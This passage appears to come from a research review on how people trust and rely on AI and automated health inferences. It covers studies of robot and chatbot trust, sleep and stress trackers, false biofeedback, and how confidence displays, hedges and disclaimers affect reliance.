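| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before the trip, participants watched the robot prepare food well or badly and read good or bad customer reviews. A good demonstration raised initial trust from 3.5 to 6.5, but after a week the gap had shrunk to less than a point. In all, 64 of the 110 cats died, and neither the demonstration nor the reviews detectably changed the number of deaths or how often participants checked.

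The robot's record justified less confidence than it seemed to. On safari days, participants saw pictures of the jungle but not the feeding result. By the end of the third week, the average participant had made about eight checks. At the 95% confidence level, eight successes in a row are compatible with a robot that fails on up to 31% of days (1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31). Even 21 observed successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%.

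Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that nearly anyone might trust a machine with such a record, and that people might check more often if a real pet were at risk. Their participants were also young, with an average age of 25.6. The study still shows that people came to check less without having learned much.

A missed feeding eventually becomes obvious, unlike many wrong inferences about mood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. In the first of its four experiments, 123 students each had five text conversations about science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always argued against the student's own answer. Students learned the correct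 answer after every conversation.

With this feedback, they adjusted somewhat. The model won the fifth argument 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. A good record also made a later error more persuasive. After four correct answers, the model won 96% of the 24 arguments in which it then defended a false answer.

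In the fifth conversation, students across all three groups accepted 82% of the wrong answers and 76% of the right ones, so they did not tell right advice from wrong. Over-reliance was therefore 82%, and under-reliance, the share of right answers they did not accept, was 24%.

Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded people 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, which was not a reliable difference. These figures are not over-reliance rates, because the model was right in about half of the final arguments. The model was also trying to persuade people, whereas a health product's errors are usually accidental.

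Studies differ on how much people trust AI at first. *Empowerment or disempowerment?* (2026) argues that consistent and personal answers build older adults' trust in generative AI gradually over repeated consultations. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Trust in the feeding robot began at the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because the robot was unfamiliar, while most students already knew what a chatbot could do.

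### Months in real homes

The closest evidence from homes is old. *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, by Ho, Kiff and colleagues, describes a trial that the American company Honeywell ran in eleven older people's homes from March to July 2003. The system, I.L.S.A., monitored residents with sensors and telephoned them if they seemed to have forgotten their medicine.

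Most residents still looked at its reports every day after several months. Checking declined on the imaginary safari, but there it meant giving up a day out, while the residents could read the reports on a touch screen at home.

Several residents disliked the reminder calls so much that they opened their pill container on time without taking anything, for what Ho and colleagues call legitimate reasons, and the system recorded a dose. One of these residents also used the system's report to remember whether she had taken her pill, so she could have missed a dose because of a false record she had created herself.

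*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that more recent studies that follow people over time also find that trust keeps changing. It advises that care robots need to behave consistently and explain their faults to keep people's trust.

### When people notice an error

After the feeding robot failed, average trust fell from 7.8 to 3.4, well below where it had started. It fell further among people who had read good reviews (to 3.0) than among those who had read bad ones (to 3.9). Checking rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 times a week, but that figure includes the days before the failures, and people on safari didn't see the failures as they happened.

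People may react differently to errors depending on their age. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), assistive robots made mistakes while feeding and bathing ten younger adults (median age 26) and nine older adults (median age 83). The younger group's trust fell after the feeding robot began making mistakes and stayed low. The older group did not follow the same pattern and more often judged the feeding robot on its cost, ethics or acceptability. The older group was small and lived in a different setting from the younger group, so the difference could easily have causes other than age.

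A system can also seem to have made an error when it has worked as designed. One I.L.S.A. resident received a reminder for medicine she had already taken, because she had taken it one minute outside the permitted window. Another complained that the system had missed a change in her routine, though it was never built to detect such changes. At least one resident said she didn't trust the system as a result. Ho and colleagues expect some users to give up on such a system after its first or second failure.

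### People who stop paying attention

Distrust is common among people who track stress. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* is based on interviews with 17 people in China, most of whom wore Huawei devices. All were excited about the stress feature at first, but after one or two months nearly all checked it much less. One man went from checking it at least ten times a day to checking it twice.

This was partly because the novelty wore off and the devices did not alert them at stressful moments. The readings also didn't match their experience. A man who had just lost his temper saw only "medium" stress. Another worried about his mortgage every month, but his watch never showed it. A third got high readings while watching films and singing karaoke. He suspected the setup questionnaire was the cause, so he retook it with more cheerful answers. His scores fell a little but still seemed too high to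 him.

Only one of the 17 participants understood that the watch measured a bodily response, and he remained the most engaged. The others were right to reject the score as a measure of their feelings, but some may have dismissed accurate information about their bodies. Nearly all the participants still wore their devices, so the interviews show people ignoring one feature rather than abandoning a tracker.

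Some people do abandon the device. Dritsa and Houben describe someone who bought a heart-rate monitor to manage anxiety and stopped using it after hearing that it was inaccurate. A secondhand claim was enough to change this person's behavior, whereas reviews of the feeding robot soon lost their effect. Dritsa and Houben also cite evidence that users tolerate consistent errors but care more about accuracy when their health is at stake.

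Exercisers with strong bodily awareness mostly trust their feelings over the data, but even they could be misled when a reading happens to match a mistaken feeling and reinforces it.

Early users of health chatbots were cautious too. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of these followed the advice, but only about 19% checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Perhaps many treated the answers as background reading and saw no reason to follow or check them. The survey didn't establish whether the advice was right, so we don't know whether users were right to reject it. It also predates the wider use of health chatbots recorded in the multinational survey published in December 2025.

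### Who defers more

| Characteristic | Likely effect | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Older age | More over-reliance in demanding tasks | Several experiments, but surveys of trust conflict |
| Memory impairment | More deference | Inferred from normal ageing |
| Health anxiety | Unclear | Individual cases only |
| Familiarity with AI | More trust | Surveys of attitudes and use, not of accepted errors |

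Ho ran the most relevant experiment on age, using a simulated medication aid. The aid told participants which medicines to take, when and in what dose, but it sometimes omitted a dose or gave the wrong amount. Older participants trusted the aid more than younger ones. They were also more likely to miss a medicine when the aid omitted it and to take a wrong dose when the aid suggested one. The problem was worse when the aid was highly reliable, but it was still frequent when the aid was right only 67.5% of the time.

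The older participants monitored the aid at least as much as the younger ones did, so inattention doesn't explain the age difference. Ho and colleagues suggest working memory as a cause, because noticing a wrong instruction requires a person to remember the correct schedule and compare the instruction with it. The age difference also seems to require a heavy workload. Earlier flight-simulator studies found no difference when participants had one or two tasks, but a study with three tasks found one. The diabetes app that Pak and colleagues tested presented one question at a time, which could explain why older people depended on it only slightly more than students did.

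Surveys, however, often find more trust among younger people. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey from August 2026, 880 people who had used AI for health rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The average was 4.21 among those aged 25 to 34 and 1.76 among those aged 65 and over. The researchers recruited through social media, so the older respondents may not be typical. The age difference also depends on the kind of system. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* lists studies in which younger people had more trust than older people in voice assistants, but less in automation, self-driving cars and a virtual clinician.

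*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the same split between behaviour and opinion, with older adults over-depending on imperfect automation in experiments but expressing more negative views of self-driving cars in surveys. For example, a woman of 80 may dislike the idea of AI and never open a chatbot, yet follow a wrong reminder from the device her daughter installed, because she can't recall what the doctor prescribed.

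Ho's explanation concerns normal ageing, and none of this evidence comes from people with dementia. They would probably defer more, since a person who can't remember taking a pill has nothing to compare with the device's record. Deferring is often right in that situation, but they can't tell when it isn't.

There is even less evidence on anxiety. One of the exercisers with a Whoop band became "a little bit obsessed" with the morning score, felt anxious when it was low, and eventually put off looking at it. This shows that scores can affect someone's mood, but not that anxious people are more likely to believe a wrong score. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues suggest that fear about real symptoms could make people hold on to their own interpretation, while confidence in their own bodies could make them rely less on the AI.

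In the Polish survey, people who used AI more often and had better digital skills trusted it more, and Yun and Bickmore found a correlation of 0.31 between favourable attitudes to medical AI and use of chatbots for health. Neither result shows that experience increases trust, because people who trust AI presumably use it more. Habits of thought may also matter. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting the model's persuasion, although analytical thinking made no reliable difference to belief in the invented investment predictions.

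### When the ignored alert is right

A person who has learned to doubt a system will also reject some correct inferences. Whether that matters depends on how often the alerts are right and what is at stake. If p is the share of alerts that are right, an alert is worth checking when:

harm of ignoring a true alert ÷ cost of an unnecessary check > (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose a bed sensor alerts a daughter 20 times in a year to a possible infection in her father, and four of the alerts are right. Since p is 0.2, she should check each time if missing an infection is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which it almost certainly is. But 16 unnecessary visits give her a strong reason to stop going. If she ignores half of the alerts at random, her over-reliance falls from 100% to 50%, and a study that counted only the false alerts she acted on would record an improvement. Her under-reliance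 also rises from zero to 50%, leaving two of her father's infections unchecked.

The stress-tracker users probably lost little by comparison, since such scores barely correlate with the stress people feel. But their distrust may spread to the device's other readings. Ullrich and colleagues argue that people who see a system fail in one situation tend to conclude that it fails in general. Someone who has spent months dismissing a watch's stress score might then dismiss its warning of an irregular heartbeat, which an electrocardiogram could confirm.

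## What follows when a wrong inference is accepted

A false report of how someone slept may change how tired they are. It may also worry them, lead them to do the wrong thing, or make a relative or professional discount what the person says. The evidence for these consequences is uneven.

| Consequence | Strength of evidence | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| The inference changes the person's state | Moderate | Controlled experiments with mixed results |
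| Worry and over-monitoring | Weak | Interviews and clinical cases |
| Wrong action | Moderate in simulations, weak in daily life | Simulated aids, written test cases and anecdotes |
| Somebody else believes the system over the person | Weak | Studies of professionals' trust, without real patients |

### A false heartbeat

EmotionCheck is a wristband that vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat. Researchers tested it in 2016 with 67 people, in four groups, who did a public speaking task. The false slow heartbeat lowered anxiety by about 0.38 standard deviations, a small effect.

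Across this line of work, people who felt the slow vibration reported less anxiety than people who felt none. They may have accepted an inference ("my heart is slow, so I must be calm") and become calmer as a result, but the vibration may also work without that belief. *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* explains the method by entrainment, in which one bodily rhythm falls into step with another. In the first experiment it describes, researchers told participants that the altered rhythm was their real heart rate, and in a follow-up they said only that it might be.

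Studies of a wristband called doppel give further reason to doubt that belief is necessary. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues told all their participants that the wristband was measuring their blood pressure, but switched on its slow vibration for only one of two groups. That group was about 0.28 standard deviations calmer before a speech, although nobody had told them that the vibration was their pulse. The vibration may not even need to be linked to heart rate. In an eight-week trial described in *Wearables in ADHD*, 49 young adults with ADHD wore doppel with vibrations that were either fixed or linked to their heart rate. Anxiety fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

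Wang, Zhang and Macdonald found in two studies that the sound or vibration of a fast heartbeat can raise people's anxiety and heart rate.

These experiments show that false bodily signals can change a person's state, but not that the change comes from accepting an inference. Sleep scores are a better test of that because a number on a screen has no rhythm for the body to follow.

### False news about last night's sleep

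Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, gave 50 students invented results about their sleep the night before. Each student first rated how deeply they had slept. An experimenter then explained that people normally spend 20% to 25% of their sleep in REM and that those who get less tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory. The experimenter recorded the student's brainwaves for five minutes, pretended to calculate the previous night's REM sleep, and announced either 16.2% or 28.7%. The experimenter also said that people's own ratings of their sleep had little to do with its actual quality.

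The students then heard a number every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the number before it. Those given the bad figure averaged 22.1 correct answers, and those given the good figure averaged 34.8. The students' own ratings of their sleep did not predict their scores.

The experimenter knew which figure each student had received and might have influenced them. In a second experiment, with 114 students, 56 received a false figure and took the tests with a tester who didn't know which figure they had received. The gap in the adding test shrank from 12.7 points to 6.1 but remained statistically significant. Students with the good figure also came up with more words beginning with given letters, 51.0 against 43.9. Tests of matching symbols to digits and of remembering digits showed no reliable difference. Running four tests makes a chance finding more likely. The adding result (p = 0.005)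 is still significant after the usual correction for this, but the word result (p = 0.04) isn't.

Draganich and Erdal measured students' performance but did not ask them afterwards how tired they felt. Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, measured both in 63 people with insomnia. Participants wore a watch that recorded their movement and, when they got up, showed them an invented result for their sleep quality. By evening, the 32 people shown a bad result felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and sleepier (by 0.55) than the 31 shown a good one. On a vigilance test the groups differed by only 0.12, though a study of this size could miss a moderate effect.

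A gap between feelings and test results is familiar in insomnia. Semler and Harvey (2005) note that people with the condition commonly report poor concentration and memory, but that researchers have had difficulty confirming these problems objectively. It is also hard to tell how much the watch changed people's feelings and how much it changed only their reports, as with the skin-conductance signal described as stress or engagement.

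Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, found no effect from false sleep scores in a pilot study of healthy sleepers. Participants kept a sleep diary for a week, supposedly to help develop a scoring algorithm, and then received a score by email. Some saw 92 out of 100 in green beside a smiling face, and others 22 in red beside an unhappy one. Among those who completed the study, the 21 people given the bad score had no more racing thoughts at bedtime than the 25 given the good one. Over the following week, both groups reported sleeping slightly longer than before, by 8 minutes a night after the bad score and 13 after the good one, a difference that could easily be chance.

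| | Draganich and Erdal | Gavriloff and colleagues | Robson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students | People with insomnia | Healthy sleepers |
| Apparent source of the result | Brainwave recording | Watch worn overnight | Participants' own diaries |
| Period it described | Last night | Last night | The past week |
| What researchers measured | Test performance soon afterwards | Symptoms and vigilance the same day | Bedtime arousal and sleep over the next week |
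| Effect | On two of four tests | On symptoms but not vigilance | None detected |

These findings may not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. A bad score could make someone feel tired all day without affecting how they sleep that night, and the pilot did not report daytime tiredness.

The apparent source of the result could also matter. A brainwave recording or a watch might detect something the sleeper can't, whereas a score based on someone's diary reflects only what they wrote. A person who has just recorded seven good nights has good reason to dismiss a score of 22. In terms of the weighting rule, Draganich and Erdal increased the weight on the device by vouching for the technique and then telling students that their own ratings were unreliable.

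Robson and colleagues suggest that one bad score is not enough to disturb a healthy sleeper and that repeated scores might have more effect. They could not tell how long participants had looked at the email. Participants also averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire on which a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep, so good sleep may not explain why the bad score did not disturb them.

A false result can probably change how tired people say they are for several hours, at least if they have insomnia and the result seems to come from a measurement. The evidence for an effect on performance is weaker. None of the three experiments tested the effect of getting a new score every morning for months, as people who use trackers do.

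### Worry and over-monitoring

Orthosomnia is distress from chasing good sleep scores. Baron and colleagues described it in 2017 in patients whose preoccupation with tracker data had become a sleep problem of its own. Clinicians have noticed this pattern, but it is not a formal diagnosis.

It is unclear how common orthosomnia is. In *Consumer-oriented (wearable) sleep technology*, Klier, Masur and Düking (2026) reviewed 21 studies relevant to athletes and other active people. Five mentioned orthosomnia as a threat, but three of these were narrative reviews, which summarise other research. The count therefore reflects how often researchers raise the concern and can't be used to estimate how often trackers cause orthosomnia.

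Humphreys, Jensen and Gluchowski (2026), in *It's like a toxic relationship*, interviewed 11 people who wore activity trackers nearly all the time. When the data contradicted their experience, they typically believed the device. One person who was struggling to sleep felt relieved to have forgotten the watch, since there would be no bad score in the morning. The same person deliberately took it off for late nights to keep the graph looking good. Another wondered whether seeing a sleep score unconsciously made them feel more or less tired, an effect Gavriloff and colleagues found in people with insomnia.

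Humphreys and colleagues set out to study inner conflict and asked about it directly, so their interviews can't show how many users feel this way. Some participants also found their data reassuring. One who felt bad looked back over the week's entries and saw that most of the week had been fine.

People can become preoccupied with even an accurate sleep score. But a false low score gives them a reason to worry when nothing is wrong, and trying harder to sleep is unlikely to raise a score that is low because the algorithm is faulty.

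Ricci and colleagues call the habit of reading a device instead of attending to one's body "tracking dysperception". This proposed concept has no diagnostic criteria, so clinicians can't diagnose it and researchers can't yet measure how common it is. It may be a variant of an established condition that technology makes worse.

### Acting on a wrong inference

A wrong inference could lead, at worst, to mistimed medicine, needless care or delayed care. Some of the steps from inference to outcome have been observed, while others are only plausible.

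| Wrong action | Documented | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Mistimed or wrong medicine | Older people took wrong doses on the advice of a simulated aid | A false reminder at home leads to a harmful dose |
| Needless care | A columnist consulted his doctor after a chatbot gave his heart an F | Many users do the same and take up doctors' time |
| Delayed care | Chatbots recommended too little urgency in written test cases | A patient stays at home because of such advice |

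Humphreys and colleagues interviewed users who changed their behaviour because of their trackers. One rescheduled cycling after a poor sleep score, another sometimes exercised when they physically didn't feel like it, and a third used the watch's calorie count to decide what to eat. Nobody checked whether the readings behind these actions were wrong.

Volpato, del Río Carral and colleagues (2021), in *General Practitioners' Perceptions of the Use of Wearable Electronic Health Monitoring Devices*, analysed discussions among 19 Swiss family doctors, who raised a more serious concern, that wearables would encourage people to diagnose and medicate themselves. Most of the doctors had not actively used wearables in their practice, so their concern is not evidence that harm occurred. Seven of the studies reviewed by Klier and colleagues included a similar warning that poor sleep data could lead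 to misleading advice about training or recovery, but six were narrative reviews.

Delayed care is especially hard to document. A needless appointment leaves a record, whereas someone who feels reassured contacts nobody, and a doctor who sees them later may never learn what reassured them. Tests of chatbots supply only the first part of this calculation:

share of urgent cases delayed = share given advice that is not urgent enough × share of those people who accept it × share of those who would otherwise have sought care in time

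A chatbot's error rate on written cases doesn't measure how many people get care late, because that also depends on how many accept the advice and what they would have done without it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly advises staying at home in 80 of 1,000 urgent cases, and half of those 80 people accept the advice. If three quarters of those 40 would otherwise have gone to a doctor in time, the chatbot delays care for 30 people. If nearly all of the 40 would have stayed at home anyway, it delays care for almost none.

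### When somebody else believes the system

A person may correctly reject an inference about themselves and still suffer the consequences if a relative or professional accepts it. A resident who slept well might miss a morning outing because a bed monitor recorded poor sleep and the carer accepted the reading.

The closest recent evidence concerns AI summaries of patients' data. Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, asked 16 health professionals to adjust exercise plans for six invented patients, using a year of artificial data on each patient's activity, blood pressure, sleep and sitting time. For three of the patients, the professionals also saw AI-written summaries.

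They rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5 on average. Those who trusted a summary more also tended to be more confident in the plan they produced (correlation 0.46), but average confidence was nearly the same with summaries (4.38) as without them (4.27).

The summaries changed how people worked. Many participants read the summary first and then looked at particular charts to confirm it. One said they would consider skipping the raw data altogether if they had the chatbot the researchers also showed them. One participant noticed that a summary had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to a patient whose readings didn't meet the cut-offs.

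High trust was mostly reasonable in this study. When Pakianathan and colleagues checked the averages in a set of summaries, they differed from the data by about 4%. The researchers did not plant errors to see who would accept them, so the study gives no over-reliance rate. It also included no patient who could object, so the 16 participants never had to choose between "poor sleep" on a screen and a patient who insisted "I slept fine."

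A person may also seem to confirm a wrong inference about themselves. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports that a man had a restless night. His daughter phones him and asks whether he is tired after sleeping so badly. He had felt fine, but now he is less sure and says he might be a bit tired. She thinks she has two sources, the monitor and her father, although his answer came partly from the monitor's report.

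Memory problems make this harder to avoid. If the father often forgets whether he has eaten, his daughter has good reason to check a record of his meals. She may then start to doubt what he says about pain or sadness too, although he is still the best source on both. This risk is plausible, but the study of AI summaries didn't test it.

### The self-report loop

The people who build these systems can make the same mistake as the daughter:

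1. A watch shows its wearer a stress score.
2. The wearer answers a question about how stressed they feel, and the answer drifts towards the score.
3. The developer treats the answer as the truth and finds that the score agrees with it.
4. The next version of the software learns from these answers, and so partly from the previous version's output.

A simple model shows how misleading the third step can be. Suppose the score is completely unrelated to how people feel, and that both vary by the same amount. Each report is a mixture of the two, in which w is the pull of the score:

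report = (1 − w) × feeling + w × score

correlation between report and score = w ÷ √((1 − w)² + w²)

| Pull of the score (w) | Correlation of report with feeling | Correlation of report with score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

With a pull of 0.2, people's reports still closely match their feelings, so a developer would see nothing wrong with them. But the reports now make a worthless score appear modestly related to stress. Software trained on them would reproduce part of the old score, including its errors.

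The sleep experiment in people with insomnia supports the second step, since a single false result shifted participants' reports for hours. Developers train and test stress detectors on self-reports, and the Fitbit team told participants in daily emails when their bodies had reacted. The complete loop, from a false score to a worse product, is still a hypothesis. The study of 781 students provides some evidence against a strong drift. Their reports of stress were almost unrelated to their Garmin scores, which would be unlikely if the scores had strongly influenced their answers.

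Missing data can also distort the result. The tracker user who took off the watch for late nights removed some of the worst nights from the record. Training data drawn from such records would include fewer bad nights than users actually have.

### What people gain from monitoring themselves

Stress monitoring may help people even when its scores are imprecise. In *The Effects of Self-Monitoring Using a Smartwatch and Smartphone App*, de Vries, Delahaij and colleagues (2025) followed 79 Dutch police officers for five weeks without a tracker and then five weeks with a Garmin watch. The watch and its app showed them data including their sleep, stress score and "body battery".

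Eight of 15 questionnaire measures improved more during the weeks with the watch, and none became significantly worse. The effects were small, from 0.25 to 0.46 standard deviations. The largest were for perceived stress (0.46), awareness of how to regulate stress (0.41) and general well-being (0.40). With 15 measures, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so chance is an unlikely explanation for all eight. Four of them, including perceived stress and well-being, remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

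The design does not rule out other explanations. The weeks without a watch always came first, so a change in season or workload could have affected the comparison. The officers also knew when they were using a device meant to help them, and they reported every outcome themselves. If the benefit is real, it could come from paying more attention to stress and recovery, which might not require an accurate score.

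About half of the officers also answered daily questions about their mood and stress, received weekly personal reports and had access to support groups. De Vries and colleagues found no overall advantage from these additions. Officers who had them improved more in recovery after work but less in sleep problems and in confidence about changing their habits. These officers' app showed their answers alongside the watch's readings, which may help a person reflect but would make the answers a poor standard for testing the watch.

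Alerts can also prompt useful action in people who struggle to recognise their own state. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* describes a pilot randomised trial of the Anxiety Meter in autistic children. During stressful laboratory tasks, children who used it were more likely to start calming strategies, and their heart rates rose less than those of the control group.

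In people with insomnia, accurate feedback can relieve the kind of worry that false feedback might cause. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which participants became less anxious about their sleep after a movement sensor showed them that they were falling asleep sooner than they thought.

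## Safeguards in what the system says

Suppose a watch detects a raised pulse and shows its wearer the message "You are stressed." Its designers could add an estimate of how likely the message is to be correct, show the data behind it, describe the pulse instead of naming a feeling, or withhold the message when the data are poor. Such a change works if people accept fewer wrong inferences and still accept the right ones.

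Asking people how a message affected them is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small student survey, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a paragraph of advice. Paragraphs with a bold disclaimer averaged 3.40, and those with no disclaimer averaged 3.12. Because people reported being influenced even when there was no disclaimer, their ratings are weak evidence of how much the real disclaimers affected them.

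### Showing the AI's confidence

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested confidence displays in skin cancer checks, which many people do at home. They taught the warning signs to 50 people with no training in diagnosis and showed them 15 images of moles, three of them melanomas. For each image, participants answered "benign" or "cancer", saw an AI's answer and then answered again. The AI was right about 12 of the 15 images.

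Each participant saw one of four displays. Two used calibrated confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was right. The last column covers cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had at first disagreed with it.

| Display | Example | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | "Benign" | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 82% confident | 12 of 24 (50%) |
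| Calibrated percentage | 72% confident | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be | 12 of 21 (57%) |

No display reduced over-reliance. The differences could easily be due to chance, and with about 20 cases per display, only a very large effect would have shown up.

Across all four displays, participants as a group were about as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They switched in 46 of the 86 cases where it was wrong (53%) and, based on the study's other counts, in 154 of the 289 cases where they had disagreed with it and it was right (53%).

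The frequency display did help in two ways. It was the only display that led people to switch more often when the AI was more confident. It also weakened false confirmation. When a participant and the AI made the same mistake, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points out of 100 with no display and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency display.

Paying attention to the AI's confidence doesn't help when it is confidently wrong. The AI classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had correctly answered "cancer" before seeing its answer.

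People were more likely to switch if they were unsure of their first answer, were older, or described themselves as familiar with statistics. They were less likely to switch if they had first answered "cancer", so reassuring advice swayed them less than alarming advice. Their stated trust in AI made no reliable difference. Most participants were young (average age 26), so the finding on age is based on few older people.

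### How to tell whether the confidence is right

If a watch attaches "90% confident" to alerts that are right 70% of the time, a wearer who understands the figure perfectly will still trust those alerts too much. To measure calibration, researchers group a system's inferences by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share that turned out right. Two figures summarise the gaps:

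expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all inferences in the group × gap)

maximum calibration error = largest gap in any group

Suppose a watch gives 60 alerts at 90% confidence, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 40 alerts at 60% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. The expected error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, and the maximum is 0.20. A reliability diagram plots actual accuracy against stated confidence. Developers can then correct the display, for example by showing 70% wherever the software calculates 90%.

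A correction of this kind lowered the skin AI's expected error from 0.11 to 0.06 and its maximum error from 0.30 to 0.14. These figures are rough, because the researchers divided only 50 test images into ten groups. The correction changed the percentages participants saw by only about eight points on average, which may be why it did not visibly change their behaviour.

Good calibration alone isn't enough. The earlier hypothetical watch, 30% of whose alerts were right, could attach "30%" to every alert and be perfectly calibrated, but the wearer couldn't tell which alerts to believe. The same watch would need to show 77% to the wearer who was stressed more often, so a figure calibrated on one group can mislead another. A stress watch can also look better calibrated than it is, because its alerts may influence the self-reports that developers check them against.

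Ibrahim and colleagues note that the current language models behind chatbots can't reliably express uncertainty, although methods of estimating it show promise. One method is to generate several answers to the same question and see how much they differ, a check that the heart-health grades would have failed.

### Hedges in words

A chatbot's answer can also include a phrase that expresses doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Some participants worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

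| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedge made a significant difference compared with the AI without hedges. On the trust questionnaire, participants rated the system about as trustworthy with this hedge (3.86 out of 5) as without (3.90), but their desire to use it fell significantly, from 3.25 to 2.91.

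The benefit came from questions that the AI got wrong. People who saw no hedges gave the AI's wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI.

The case for first-person hedges is less clear when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group. In the "I'm not sure" group, people accepted 56% of wrong answers without a hedge and 48% of those with one. In the "It's not clear" group, they accepted 67% and 52%. The first-person hedge therefore seems to have made people warier of the system in general, while the impersonal one mainly affected the answers it was attached to. When the AI was right, the impersonal hedge reduced correct answers from 95% to 83%, while the first-person hedge reduced them only from 92% to 89%. These analyses were exploratory.

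The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers, so they did not help participants tell the two apart. A system that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help more.

Small changes in phrasing can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The two middle phrases mean nearly the same thing. The gap between them is imprecise, because every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. Even so, a designer can't assume that a phrase conveys the probability they had in mind.

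That may explain a null result in Denecke and Gabarron (2026), *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice on problems such as chest pain and rashes, some worded confidently and others tentatively. Participants rated how confident the advice sounded. Averaged from the published ratings, accurate advice scored 5.4 out of 7 when worded confidently and 5.3 when worded tentatively, while inaccurate advice scored 4.0 and 4.1. One of the "tentative" answers told someone with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of participants judged this inaccurate advice to be accurate. "Probably" is a much weaker warning than "I'm not sure". The study recorded only what people said they would do, and no clinician checked which advice was accurate.

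A range or a picture can be more precise than a phrase, but Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misread both. They cite an experiment on valuing houses in which a dot plot, which shows the possible outcomes as dots, made people slow down and think analytically.

| Format | How a stress alert might use it | Evidence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "30% likely" | No reduction in switching to wrong answers in the skin study |
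| Frequency | "3 in 10 alerts like this are right" | Same, but people took more account of the AI's confidence |
| Range | "Stress score 35 to 60" | None in these experiments |
| Dot plot | Ten dots, three of them coloured | Slower, more careful thinking about house prices |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but you may be stressed" | Fewer wrong medical answers accepted |

A range would suit a stress score like Garmin's. A reading of "35 to 60" covers both "low" and "medium" stress, so the wearer could see that the data fit either label.

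### Disclaimers

A standard disclaimer is attached to every message, so it can't help people tell which messages are wrong and at best reminds them to check.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a reminder on 400 people, who answered questions before and after seeing advice from a chatbot. For one group, the advice always ended with a note that began "Remember to verify this information". The researchers calculated a ratio:

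appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice accepted ÷ share of wrong advice accepted

A ratio of 1 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often, as participants in the skin study did. The disclaimer significantly raised the ratio on logic questions from a law school admission test. It did not do so when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, where they just gave the advice less weight. The disclaimer did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

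A third group saw the chatbot's less certain words highlighted in red and pink. On the logic questions, they accepted wrong advice less often, but they also tended to accept right advice less often. The colours showed how low a probability the model had assigned to each word, not how likely a statement was to be false.

Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. Their participants saw it on only four questions, but someone who wears a watch every day could see it hundreds of times.

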